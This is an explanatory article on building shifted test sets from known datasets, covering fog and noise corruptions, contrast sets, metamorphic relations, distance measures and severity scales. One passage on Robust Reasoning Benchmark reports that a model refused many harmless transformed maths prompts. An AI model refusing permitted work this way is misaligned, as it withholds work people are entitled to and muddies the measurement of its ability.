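# Testing Models on Adapted Reference Data: Generating Shifted Test Sets Near a Known Dataset

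## What adapted reference data are and why they are used

Testing on adapted reference data is a way to estimate how a machine-learning model will behave under new conditions before labelled data from those conditions are available. The tester takes a dataset for which the correct answers and the model's score are already known, changes it in a specified way, determines the correct answers for the changed version, and runs the same model on it. "Adapted reference data" is not an established term. In papers on the subject, researchers call such data perturbed, corrupted, shifted or counterfactual test data, or contrast sets.

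Suppose a carmaker has a classifier that names the road sign in a photograph, and 1,000 hand-labelled photographs from clear days. The classifier names 900 of the signs correctly, or 90%. A tester then runs a program that adds thin artificial fog of the same density to every photograph. The fog doesn't change which sign is in the photograph, so all the labels still apply. On the foggy copies, the classifier names 720 signs correctly, and its score drops by 18 points to 72%. Since the signs, camera angles, labels and classifier are the same, the fog is the obvious cause of the drop.

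The clear photographs are the **reference dataset**, trusted and usually labelled data on which the tester already knows how well the model performs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use "reference" similarly in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, for held-out test data or for data from an earlier period when the model did acceptably well. The foggy copies are **adapted data**, test data that someone makes by applying a stated change to the reference dataset and keeping the right answers, recomputing them or obtaining new ones.

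A photograph and its foggy copy, both given to the same model, form a **matched pair**. Comparing the results within each pair gives more information than comparing the two totals. In the example, the classifier might get 200 signs wrong in fog that it had named correctly in clear air, and get 20 right that it had named wrongly, leaving 720 correct. The total would fall by 180, but the outcome would have changed for 220 signs.

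The **neighbourhood** is the set of records or distributions that count as close to the reference, and it limits how far the tester may change a record. It is defined by a stated distance or a stated list of permitted changes. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) uses a distance, defining the neighbourhood of a single record as all the points x within some radius r of it. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) mention a common list for images: mirror images, slight rotations and mild changes of scale. They add that describing a neighbourhood takes human knowledge. For example, mirroring is harmless for pictures of cats and dogs, but it would corrupt the labels of road signs, because the mirror image of a "turn left" arrow is a "turn right" arrow.

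Data are **out-of-distribution** when they come from a different distribution than the model's training or reference data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write this condition as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the right answer. They give the example of a model that learned from photographs and must then recognise objects in paintings. The foggy signs are also out-of-distribution if the model learned only from clear days, but they differ from its training data much less than a painting would.

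### Kinds of shift

A shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the reference data and those in which people test or use the model. The conditions that differ determine what the tester has to change and whether the old answers are still correct.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relationship between an input and its answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, more of the carmaker's photographs might be taken at dusk, but the correct label for any given photograph would not change.

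In *label shift*, the share of each answer changes. A car that moves from town streets to motorways will meet fewer stop signs and more speed limits, but stop signs will look the same. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes split the joint distribution into p(y) p(x | y) and let only p(y) change. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives a medical example. Diseases cause symptoms, so when an illness becomes more common, it is natural to assume that more patients have it and that each has the usual symptoms.

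*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X), the relationship between inputs and labels. If a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning, a photograph of the sign looks the same, but its correct label changes. A tester who reused the old labels would score the model against incorrect ones.

The last kind concerns the *dynamics* of systems that evolve over time, meaning the rule that determines a system's next state from its current state and any action taken. Suppose the car brakes whenever the classifier reports a stop sign. On a wet road, the same braking leaves the car further along than on a dry road, so the camera takes its next photograph from a different place, and the difference can grow over time. Each photograph may look normal on its own, so editing photographs one at a time would miss this change.

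These kinds are easier to tell apart in theory than in a stream of data. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which users will stop renewing. If recorded listening activity falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them are about to leave. Alternatively, a failed join between two database tables may have filled in zeros for users who are as active as ever. A recorded zero would then mean "inactive or data lost" instead of just "inactive", so the link between the *recorded* input and the answer would have shifted.

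They simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) without using current labels. An estimator that treated the fall as a change in the users was off by 0.01 on average when that was true, and by 0.16 when the join had failed. Assuming that the score had not changed would have been off by only 0.09 in the failed-join case, so reproducing the wrong kind of shift can be worse than not testing at all. An estimator that assumed only the recording had changed was off by 0.05 on the failed join and by 0.41 on the real change in behaviour.

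### Why stay near the reference, and what it costs

The most obvious reason to use adapted data is that the tester still has the correct labels. Labels from new conditions often arrive late. Leest and colleagues point out that a loan default shows up months after the lending decision, and that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback. Adapted data have labels as soon as someone makes them, provided that the change leaves the labels the same or alters them in a way the tester can work out. Deciding when a change meets this condition is a task in itself.

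Keeping the adapted data close to the reference data also isolates the cause of a change in a model's performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Each corruption was applied at five levels of severity, with the labels unchanged. Error on the clean photographs had fallen from 43.5% for AlexNet, an early neural network for images, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the newer architectures in the extra error caused by the corruptions, which could not have been inferred from the clean error rates alone.

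However, an edit isolates the intended change only to the extent that it alters nothing else. The ImageNet-C pictures are lightly compressed files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich disclose this small unintended change, but a less precise editing program could easily introduce a larger one.

Collecting new data is also laborious. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) gives the example of a plate with utensils beside it. Testing whether the utensils confuse a model requires pictures that match the original dataset in background, camera angle, zoom and style of plate, and differ only in the utensils. Such pictures are hard to find without access to the process that produced the originals, so altering existing pictures is often more practical.

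Yu and colleagues argue that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so any sensible test has to assume some limit on the type and degree of the shift. A model would be expected to fail far outside that limit, so testers would learn little from using the most unfamiliar data available.

A test of this sort covers only the changes that someone thought of and was able to produce. If the carmaker never thinks of low sun behind the sign, a good score in fog will not show how the model handles it. Leest and colleagues criticize earlier tests with injected faults for the same limit, because their designers listed the failure modes in advance. Using a generative model to produce the changes does not remove the limit. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, warn that such a model may produce many near-copies of a few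 samples, and that unrepresentative training data make suitable new data hard to generate.

### Fresh test sets, training augmentation and adversarial examples

Three other practices look similar and answer different questions.

A **fresh test set** consists of newly collected records. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could, with the same photo-hosting site, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions, and gathered 10,000 new pictures. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on these pictures, and 3 to 15 on a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Recht and colleagues added no fog or noise, and attributed the loss to the new pictures being slightly harder because of how people had selected them. Someone listing changes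 to test would be unlikely to think of that one, which is the best argument for fresh data.

Such a drop is hard to interpret. Recht and colleagues split it into chance, a real difference between the two collections, and the effect of years of tuning models against the old test set. Chance was too small to explain the drop, and they could not separate the other two causes for any single model. They therefore compared many models and found that the ranking hardly changed and that better models lost less, which counts against the tuning explanation. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the quality of the new pictures to that of the old. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Matched pairs avoid this bias because both halves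 begin as the same picture.

A language model's score on the reference data may be inflated, because test questions leak into the vast amounts of text that models learn from. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) checked for this with new problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular arithmetic test. Accuracy dropped by up to 8% for some models and by little or nothing for the frontier models of the time. Researchers can also adapt the existing questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) reworded all 1,319 GSM8K test questions for experiments on leakage, keeping the numbers and answers the same.

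Leakage can make this kind of comparison misleading. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Rewording the problems, or changing only the numbers, reduced performance to the baseline however many copies the model had seen. A drop after rewording therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is sensitive to wording, because the model may never have been able to do the problems. This is why the definition of a reference dataset includes the word "trusted".

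**Training augmentation** makes many of the same edits but adds the altered records to the training data to improve the model. Training on an edit can make it less useful for testing, because a classifier trained on the carmaker's artificial fog may have learned to handle only that fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for models to handle other types. Some augmentations would make poor test items even for a model that had not trained on them. The mixup method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion, and a picture that is 70% stop sign and 30% speed limit has no single right answer.

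An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, in order to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two measures side by side. For a classifier f, an input x and its answer y:

- corruption robustness is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over corruptions c, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world;
- adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all added distortions δ smaller than some budget b.

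An average over likely changes suits a carmaker who wants to know about weather, while the minimum suits one who expects sabotage. A poor adversarial result is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary fog, because the distortion that produces the minimum may hardly ever occur unless somebody makes it on purpose. Papers differ in what they call adversarial. Zha and colleagues also count added noise and blur as adversarial samples, so readers may need to check whether a paper searched for the worst case or only applied a change.

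### Where the practice comes from

Software testers had the core idea well before most of this work. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed making new test cases from ones a program had already passed. In one of their examples, a faulty program searches for numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25 but fails on the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, which reveals the bug. Another program finds the shortest route through a network. Nobody can easily check the answer in a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the reversed query can test the program even without a known right answer.

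Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It states that if two inputs are related in one specified way, their outputs must be related in another. *Gimitest* (2026) applies metamorphic relations to reinforcement learning policies, the rules a trained agent uses to choose its actions. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) calls the original and derived inputs together a metamorphic group, and the smallest such group is a matched pair. Adapted reference data usually have an advantage over the route-finding example because the reference records have labels.

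Statistics has a related habit in sensitivity analysis, where the analyst varies an assumption or an input and sees whether the conclusion survives. The notion of a neighbourhood owes more to learning theory. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, or penalty for error, at the training points themselves. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each point xᵢ with a small cloud of probability around it, kept the label yᵢ, and minimised the average over the clouds:

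(1/n) Σᵢ E[ loss(f(x′), yᵢ) ], with x′ drawn from the cloud around xᵢ.

For handwritten characters, the cloud can stretch along shifts and rotations, which don't change which character is written. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) treats data augmentation and adversarial training as forms of this principle. These uses all concern training, but if the model is fixed and the xᵢ are test records, the same expression gives the model's expected loss on adapted data that keep the original labels.

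The tester first specifies the shift, the right answers and how far the data may differ from the reference. The tester then produces the data, using a method that depends on what is to change. This may involve editing individual records, reweighting the dataset, changing a system's dynamics, generating new situations near recorded trajectories, or altering the tasks and tools of language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions. Finally, the tester measures how much the model's behaviour changes and judges how well the result predicts what happens under real shifts.

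## Specifying the shift, the right answer and the distance from the reference

The tester has to choose the shift, the right answers and the permitted distance together, because each choice affects the others. For example, a road sign's label is still correct in thin fog, but not in fog thick enough to hide the sign.

### What changes, and by what mechanism

In Leest and colleagues' music-streaming example, a change in users' behaviour and a failed table join could each explain the fall in recorded activity. Two common methods of estimating a model's score without current labels each assume one of these causes.

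*Importance weighting* assumes that the mix of users has changed. It leaves the reference records unchanged but counts some more than others. If users with zero recorded activity make up 10% of the reference data and 30% of the current data, each of their reference records counts three times. This works if a recorded zero means the same thing in both periods. After a failed join, many of the current zeros belong to active users who will probably renew, but the reference users who count three times had mostly stopped listening and were likely to leave.

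*Optimal transport* assumes that the records have changed but the people have not. It pairs each current record with a labelled reference record so that the total distance within pairs is small, then copies the labels across. This suits a failed join, which changes only the recorded activity. But if users really have lost interest, someone who now barely listens may get the label "renewed" from a reference user who listened every day.

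The F1 errors given earlier came from these two estimators. Leest and colleagues simulated the change in behaviour by adding low-activity users, and the failed join by setting the activity of a random half of the records to zero. The table gives the average errors over 30 random draws and adds a case with both changes.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
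|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, which seems quite likely in a working business, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

As a remedy, Leest and colleagues propose using information about how the data pipeline produced each record. Many pipelines already log whether a join succeeded, how old a stored summary was, or which version of the code ran. A tester can compare these logs between the reference period and the current one, then reproduce each change separately.

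Suppose the logs show that users' ages are missing from 60% of current records, and that the pipeline fills each gap with 33. The tester deletes ages from the reference records at the same rate and replaces them with 33. Next, the tester reweights the reference records to match the current users, using only features that the fault did not touch, such as country and listening activity. Including age would make the fault look like an increase in 33-year-old users. The tester then runs the model on the altered records and scores its predictions against the known labels, using the weights.

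They wrote similar recipes for failed joins, out-of-date summaries, delayed event streams, changed lookup tables and partial software updates. For an out-of-date summary, for example, the tester replaces the fresh summary with an archived one that is equally out of date.

Leest and colleagues tested the combined method on twelve public tabular datasets and three sets of time-ordered records, covering subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The populations differed naturally between periods or groups, but the researchers injected the faults. With missing data on the twelve datasets, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.026 for the combined method, against 0.040 for importance weighting, 0.048 for assuming no change and 0.122 for optimal transport. With out-of-date summaries in the subscription data, the combined method was off by 0.085 and importance weighting by 0.170. On the loan data with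 missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error in estimated F1 than the combined method (0.029 against 0.034).

The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help. The tester scores the model with all the current changes in place, undoes one fault, and scores it again. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the share of records a fault affected was a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. A failed join affected a substantial share of the records in week 6, but repairing it would have improved the score only a little. Repairing a changed payment lookup would have improved it the most.

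In these experiments, Leest and colleagues assumed that the tester had identified the faults correctly. When they injected four faults at once and hid some of them, the estimates improved as more of the faults became known, but they did not test the effect of identifying the wrong fault. The method also missed a sharp drop in week 8 of the simulated deployment, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. Reweighting cannot reproduce a change in how otherwise similar users behave. A tester without useful logs could produce one adapted dataset for each plausible cause and report all the scores to show the uncertainty.

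A tester can also produce concept shift while leaving the inputs unchanged. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) does this with a causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes. The experiment changed only the coefficients linking one input, interference with work, to the outcome, treatment. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare the distributions of two samples, found no significant change in any input. This result alone does not prove that the input distributions stayed the same, but they should have, because the altered equation comes after the inputs in the causal order.

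### The right answer after the change

The **expected answer** is the output that counts as correct for an adapted record. Depending on the mechanism, it may match the reference answer, follow from it by a known rule, or have to come from a person or simulator.

The right answer stays the same when a change affects only how the facts are recorded or presented. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulate faulty sensors in forecasting tasks such as air pollution and wind-turbine output. A stuck sensor corrupts the model's input history but doesn't change the pollution itself, so the right forecast is still the pollution level that followed. Windmann and colleagues exclude changes in the physical process from their scores because the old targets would no longer be right.

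For other changes, the tester can calculate the new answer. If the tester converts a temperature series from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct forecast converts the same way. Language tasks have looser rules. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such rules from 44 papers. A paraphrase should not change the answer, whereas swapping "parent" and "child" in a question about how two people are related should reverse it. Some rules give only the direction of the change, not its size. For example, adding an emphatic adverb to a film review should strengthen the predicted sentiment.

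Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that such rules are attractive because a tester can write one once and apply it to any number of inputs. But a rule without a label can miss errors. In about 27% of the test groups that Cho and colleagues ran, the model's original answer was wrong but the rule still held, often because the model gave a similarly wrong answer to the altered question. With a labelled reference record, the tester can catch such an error by checking the original answer against the label.

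If no rule applies, the tester needs a new answer. Programs that generate unusual test images usually assume that each image keeps the label of the picture it came from. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) checks this assumption by having people judge whether each generated input is valid and which label it should have. The carmaker's wet-road test needs a simulator instead, because a person cannot tell from the original photographs where the car would have stopped. The altered causal model in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also has to generate new outcomes, since keeping the old ones would undo the change being tested.

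Choosing the wrong rule can make a correct model appear to fail. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 of the rules, and found violations in 18% of them. They then checked more than 900 violations by hand, and only about 62% were real faults. In one false alarm, a program meant to add a harmless spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and the test still required the same answer. Other false alarms came from questions with two good answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer before the edit and the other afterwards has made no mistake.

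The carmaker could make the same error with fog. Suppose fog completely hides the sign in 100 of the 1,000 foggy photographs, and the classifier gets all 100 wrong. Its overall score is 72%, but it correctly names 720 of the 900 visible signs, or 80%. The 80% is the relevant figure if the carmaker wants to know whether the classifier can read signs in fog. The invisible signs need a different expected answer, perhaps "no sign detected".

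### How far the data may move

A distance lets the tester check whether a record is in the neighbourhood of the reference data. There are several ways to measure distance, and the choice can change which records count as close.

The simplest distance measure is a norm of the difference between the raw inputs. For two pictures x and x′, the L2 distance is √Σᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. It is easy to calculate but doesn't account for what the pixels depict. Changing the "30" on a distant speed-limit sign to "80" makes the old label wrong but alters only a few pixels. Light fog can easily produce a larger distance because it alters nearly every pixel, even though the label stays right.

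A distance in a learned representation compares what a trained network computes from the two inputs. LPIPS, which is common for images, adds up the squared differences between a network's internal activations at several layers. It tends to agree with human judgements of similarity better than pixel-wise distances such as the L2 norm do. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared LPIPS with the L2 norm by scaling several kinds of altered picture so that each lay at an L2 distance of 50 from its original. The pictures from the paper's own generator were still far from the originals on LPIPS.

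Closeness in appearance is also different from closeness in meaning, and Mukhoti and colleagues used the two to define three categories of out-of-distribution image:

- *Shifted* images look different from the training images but mean the same, like a pencil sketch of a stop sign.
- *Near* images look similar but mean something else, or nothing, like pieces of a stop sign in a scrambled order.
- *Far* images differ in both respects, like a hospital X-ray given to the road-sign classifier.

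Shifted images can keep their original labels, but near images belong to none of the known classes, and a model should recognise this even though they may look closer to the reference. Mukhoti and colleagues trained one generator to make shifted images and another to make near ones, using LPIPS to measure difference in appearance and disagreement among a group of classifiers as a proxy for difference in meaning. A separate group of classifiers mostly gave the shifted images their original labels, but not the near ones. This is some evidence that the generators worked, though human labels would be better evidence.

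The near images were hard to detect. Mukhoti and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random outside image as stranger than a random familiar one. One of the stronger detectors of the time reached an AUROC of 99.2% on a collection of textures but only 88.6% on the near images. An existing collection of species photographs was even harder, at 77.3%, so closeness in appearance was not the only source of difficulty.

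Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs*, make a similar distinction for models that handle both images and text. They measure how far a dataset lies from ordinary photographs in the model's representation, and separately whether images with the same label cluster together there. Pictures of Pokémon, which are cartoon creatures, are close to ordinary photographs by the first measure, but they don't cluster by their type labels. A tester who measured only distance would call this dataset near and miss why a model struggles with it.

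With text, testers often use a list of permitted edits instead of a continuous distance. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for language-model agents, assigns a weight to each kind of edit to a task description and adds up the weights of the edits applied. Level 0.1 allows synonyms, 0.2 adds reordering and distracting details, and 0.3 adds paraphrases and corrections. Readers can see exactly which edits each level permits, but the numbers only rank the levels. A description at 0.2 is not necessarily twice as far from the original as one at 0.1, or twice as hard.

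Finally, the tester can measure a divergence between whole distributions, without matching individual records. Wasserstein-1 is a popular choice. For a single variable, when both datasets have the same number of readings, it is calculated by sorting each set and averaging the gaps between readings of the same rank. For example, the distance between the readings 10, 20 and 30 and the readings 15, 25 and 35 is 5.

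A large divergence does not always mean a harmful shift. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested this on two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, with three traffic datasets. It compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another. In seven of the nine comparisons, the models did as well or better under the shift. In one dataset, the weekend shift had the lowest Wasserstein-1 distance of the three but raised forecast error by up to 29%.

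This is partly because these models subtract the average of the recent readings, divide by their standard deviation, make a forecast on that scale and convert it back. If every reading rises by b, including the future ones, the forecast also rises by b and the error stays the same. The Wasserstein-1 distance is |b|, which can be arbitrarily large. But a change in the daily traffic pattern remains after the rescaling and can make the forecast worse even when the overall distribution barely changes.

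This argument applies only to models that rescale their inputs in this way, and nine comparisons are not many. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study across datasets that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and forecasting loss. Still, their counterexample shows that distance alone doesn't establish harm. The tester can use the distance to state how much the data changed, but has to run the model to find out whether the change matters.

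### Setting the severity scale

**Severity** is the size of the change the tester applies, on a scale fixed before the test. Windmann and colleagues use a scale from 0 (no fault) to 1 (the strongest fault they test). At severity 1, random noise has a standard deviation equal to that of the sensor's normal readings, and a gap in the data covers half the history the model receives. For most faults, the number of affected sensor channels also grows with severity, up to half of those eligible.

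Testers can use these endpoints to compare models across datasets, but Windmann and colleagues did not estimate them from how often such faults occur. The same severity may also represent different physical faults in different sensors. The researchers therefore recommend checking the results against a system's own recorded faults, and testers can recalibrate the scale by changing the settings.

To set a severity scale from field records, the tester measures the quantity that the editing program will change in each past episode. Suppose the carmaker has two years of visibility readings from roadside weather stations. Visibility was below 400 metres in half of the foggy hours and below 100 metres in one in twenty. The tester could set severity 0.5 at 400 metres and severity 1 at 100 metres, then produce fog to match. To estimate average performance in fog, the tester would draw each severity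 as often as it occurs in the records. Drawing severities evenly between 0 and 1, as Windmann and colleagues do, gives severe faults more weight than they have in a system where most faults are mild.

The approach of Leest and colleagues does this directly, by copying the rate of missing values or the age of a summary from current logs. However, field records leave out faults that nobody noticed and conditions that have not happened yet, so it may be worth adding a level beyond the worst recorded case and labelling it as hypothetical.

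A tester who has no field records can scale the change to the reference data. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) adds noise to numeric columns in proportion to each column's variance in the clean data, on a fixed schedule from mild to strong. The severity therefore doesn't depend on whether a column is in grams or kilograms. Scaling doesn't make the noise realistic, and the paper treats a pass as valid only for the kind of noise tested.

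The tester should fix the scale before seeing the results because the choice of endpoint can determine whether the classifier passes. Suppose the carmaker requires 80% accuracy at the highest severity, and the classifier scores 85% in moderate fog and 60% in dense fog. Someone who has seen both scores can make the classifier pass by ending the scale at moderate fog, or make it fail by extending the scale to dense fog. Either endpoint might sound reasonable afterwards. The tester should also fix the rule for the expected answer and the distance in advance, for the same reason.

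Bishi and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their protocol and registering their predictions before they evaluated the shifts. A tester may still need a trial run to check whether an edit works. Cho and colleagues examined preliminary outputs by hand before setting the similarity scores at which two answers would count as the same or different. Trial records should stay out of the final test. If the results suggest testing another level of severity, the tester can add it and report it separately from the planned levels.

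## Editing individual records and checking the results

Once the tester has chosen the shift, the expected answer and the severity scale, the most direct way to make adapted data is to alter the reference records one at a time. A program can apply the same transformation to every record, or an expert can edit each one by hand. If a change is hard to write as a rule, a model can learn it from examples, or an image or language generator can follow a written description. Each of these methods can change things the tester meant to leave alone, so someone has to check the edited records before drawing conclusions from a score.

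### Fixed transformations

A fixed transformation is a program with a setting for severity. ImageNet-C, for example, contains 75 altered copies of each reference photograph, one for each of 15 corruptions at five severities.

The carmaker's fog program could work the same way by mixing each pixel with a light grey:

new pixel = (1 − s) × old pixel + s × grey

Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. If the grey is 200 and s is 0.5, black lettering goes from 0 to 100 and its white background from 255 to about 228. The contrast halves, from 255 to about 128. Raising s in fixed steps gives a graded series that anyone with the program can reproduce.

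The tester has exact control, but only over what the formula describes. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but this program greys a sign at 100 metres as much as a sign at 10. A classifier could do well on the artificial fog and still miss distant signs in real fog. Adding distance to the formula would help, but the tester would then need to know each sign's distance.

Fixed transformations also work on text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 of them to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, without changing the numbers, the logic or the answer. One reverses the order of the words, another writes the text along a winding path through a grid, and another alternates the words of two problems. The prompt explains the rule, and the model has to decode the text before solving the problem.

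To guard against unintended changes, Golikov and colleagues run a script that undoes each transformation and confirm that it recovers the original problem. They also clean the formatting of every problem, including the unaltered ones. This prevents string reversal from accidentally creating a control code, such as a backspace that silently deletes a character. Both versions of a problem go through the same cleaning, so the cleaning cannot explain a difference in their scores.

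Of the eight models tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the altered prompts, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of them. A refusal lowers the score without showing whether the model could have solved the problem. The other five were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their average accuracy across the transformations fell by up to 54%, and on some transformations by up to 100%. Part of the drop may come from the limit of about 32,000 tokens (word pieces) on each response, because decoding uses some of those tokens and an unfinished answer counts as wrong.

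### Expert edits that change the right answer

A program that changes what a record means is much harder to write. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make such changes by hand in ten language datasets.

The aim was to expose models that score well by exploiting accidental patterns. In one dataset, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the answer is "yes", so a model can learn to answer "no" whenever it sees "cat". An ordinary test set from the same source contains the same pattern, so the shortcut works there too.

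To make a **contrast set**, an expert first lists the abilities that the dataset is supposed to test. The expert then picks a test record, makes a small edit that changes the right answer, and writes down the new answer. In one of the datasets, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. If the sentence correctly mentions two dogs, changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes it false. The experts work without looking at a model's outputs, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks.

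A contrast set for a record x is a sample from the set {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, usually with an answer y′ that differs from the original y. Gardner and colleagues never calculate the distance d but let the experts judge what counts as a small edit, so another team might define the neighbourhood differently.

The table gives results for four of the ten datasets. The scoring rule differs between tasks, so the rows are not directly comparable. In the last column, a set counts only if the model is right on the original and on every edited version.

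| Task | Original test (%) | Edited records (%) | Whole set right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Answer questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Find which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last column depends on how many versions a set contains. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each version right, it would get both versions in a pair right 64% of the time and all versions in a set of six right 26% of the time.

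Still, this column can show something that the averages don't. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". If the model's successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right in 17.3%, and the lowest rate possible given the two averages is 10.7%. This suggests that the model often attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences, whatever came after "with", and so got only one of them right.

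The edited records might also be harder than the originals. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original records and their edited versions in each of four datasets, and nobody answered edits they had written. On the film reviews, people scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. On a dataset about who or what a passage refers to, people's scores fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, while the model's fell from 70.5% to 55.4%. Some of the model's drop on that dataset may therefore come from harder or less clear questions.

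Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 records, but the grammatical edits took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can reveal a model's errors near the original record but can't rule them out, because no expert can write every possible edit.

### Two small edits to one mathematics problem

The models in that study are long out of date, but researchers have since applied similar ideas to mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into templates so that a program could vary the names and numbers. Another project did the same for MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, and found relative drops in accuracy of 58% to 80% in models up to GPT-4. Such edits can expose a model that has memorised an answer, but not one that has memorised a method, because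 the method still works on the edited problem.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, therefore made two edits to each problem. The simple edit keeps the solution method, and the hard edit makes it fail. One of their problems asks for the range of a function, meaning all the values that y can take:

| Version | Function | Rewritten | Values y can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1) | x + 2, with x ≠ −1 | All except 1 |
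| Simple edit | y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 2) | x + 1, with x ≠ −2 | All except −1 |
| Hard edit | y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 0) | x + 3 + 2/x, with x ≠ 0 | At most 3 − 2√2, or at least 3 + 2√2 |

In the original problem, the numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), and x + 1 cancels, leaving y = x + 2. But x cannot be −1, because that would make the denominator zero, so y can never be 1. The simple edit changes a single digit, and the same steps still work, except that x + 2 cancels instead.

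The hard edit changes the same digit to 0, so nothing cancels. The solver has to notice that x + 2/x is at least 2√2 when x is positive and at most −2√2 when x is negative. Adding 3 shows that y takes no value between about 0.17 and 5.83.

GPT-4o applied the original problem's steps to the hard version. It rewrote the function, noted that y goes to infinity in both directions, ruled out x = 0, and answered that y can be anything except 0. This is wrong because y equals 0 when x = −1 and never equals 1.

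The illustration of this problem in *MATH-Perturb* contains a mistake. For the original and the simple edit, it gives the missing values of y as −1 and −2, which are the values that x cannot take, and it treats a model's matching answers as correct. The mistake may be only in the illustration, but someone solving the problem from scratch would catch this kind of error.

The full benchmark has 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. For each problem, one of 12 doctoral students wrote a simple edit and a hard edit. Huang and colleagues required every edit to be as small as possible and to change the answer. They then tested whether a text-similarity search could match each edited problem to its original among all 279. On a scale where 1 means that the original always came first, the simple edits scored 0.995 and the hard edits 0.986, so textual distance alone would hardly distinguish them.

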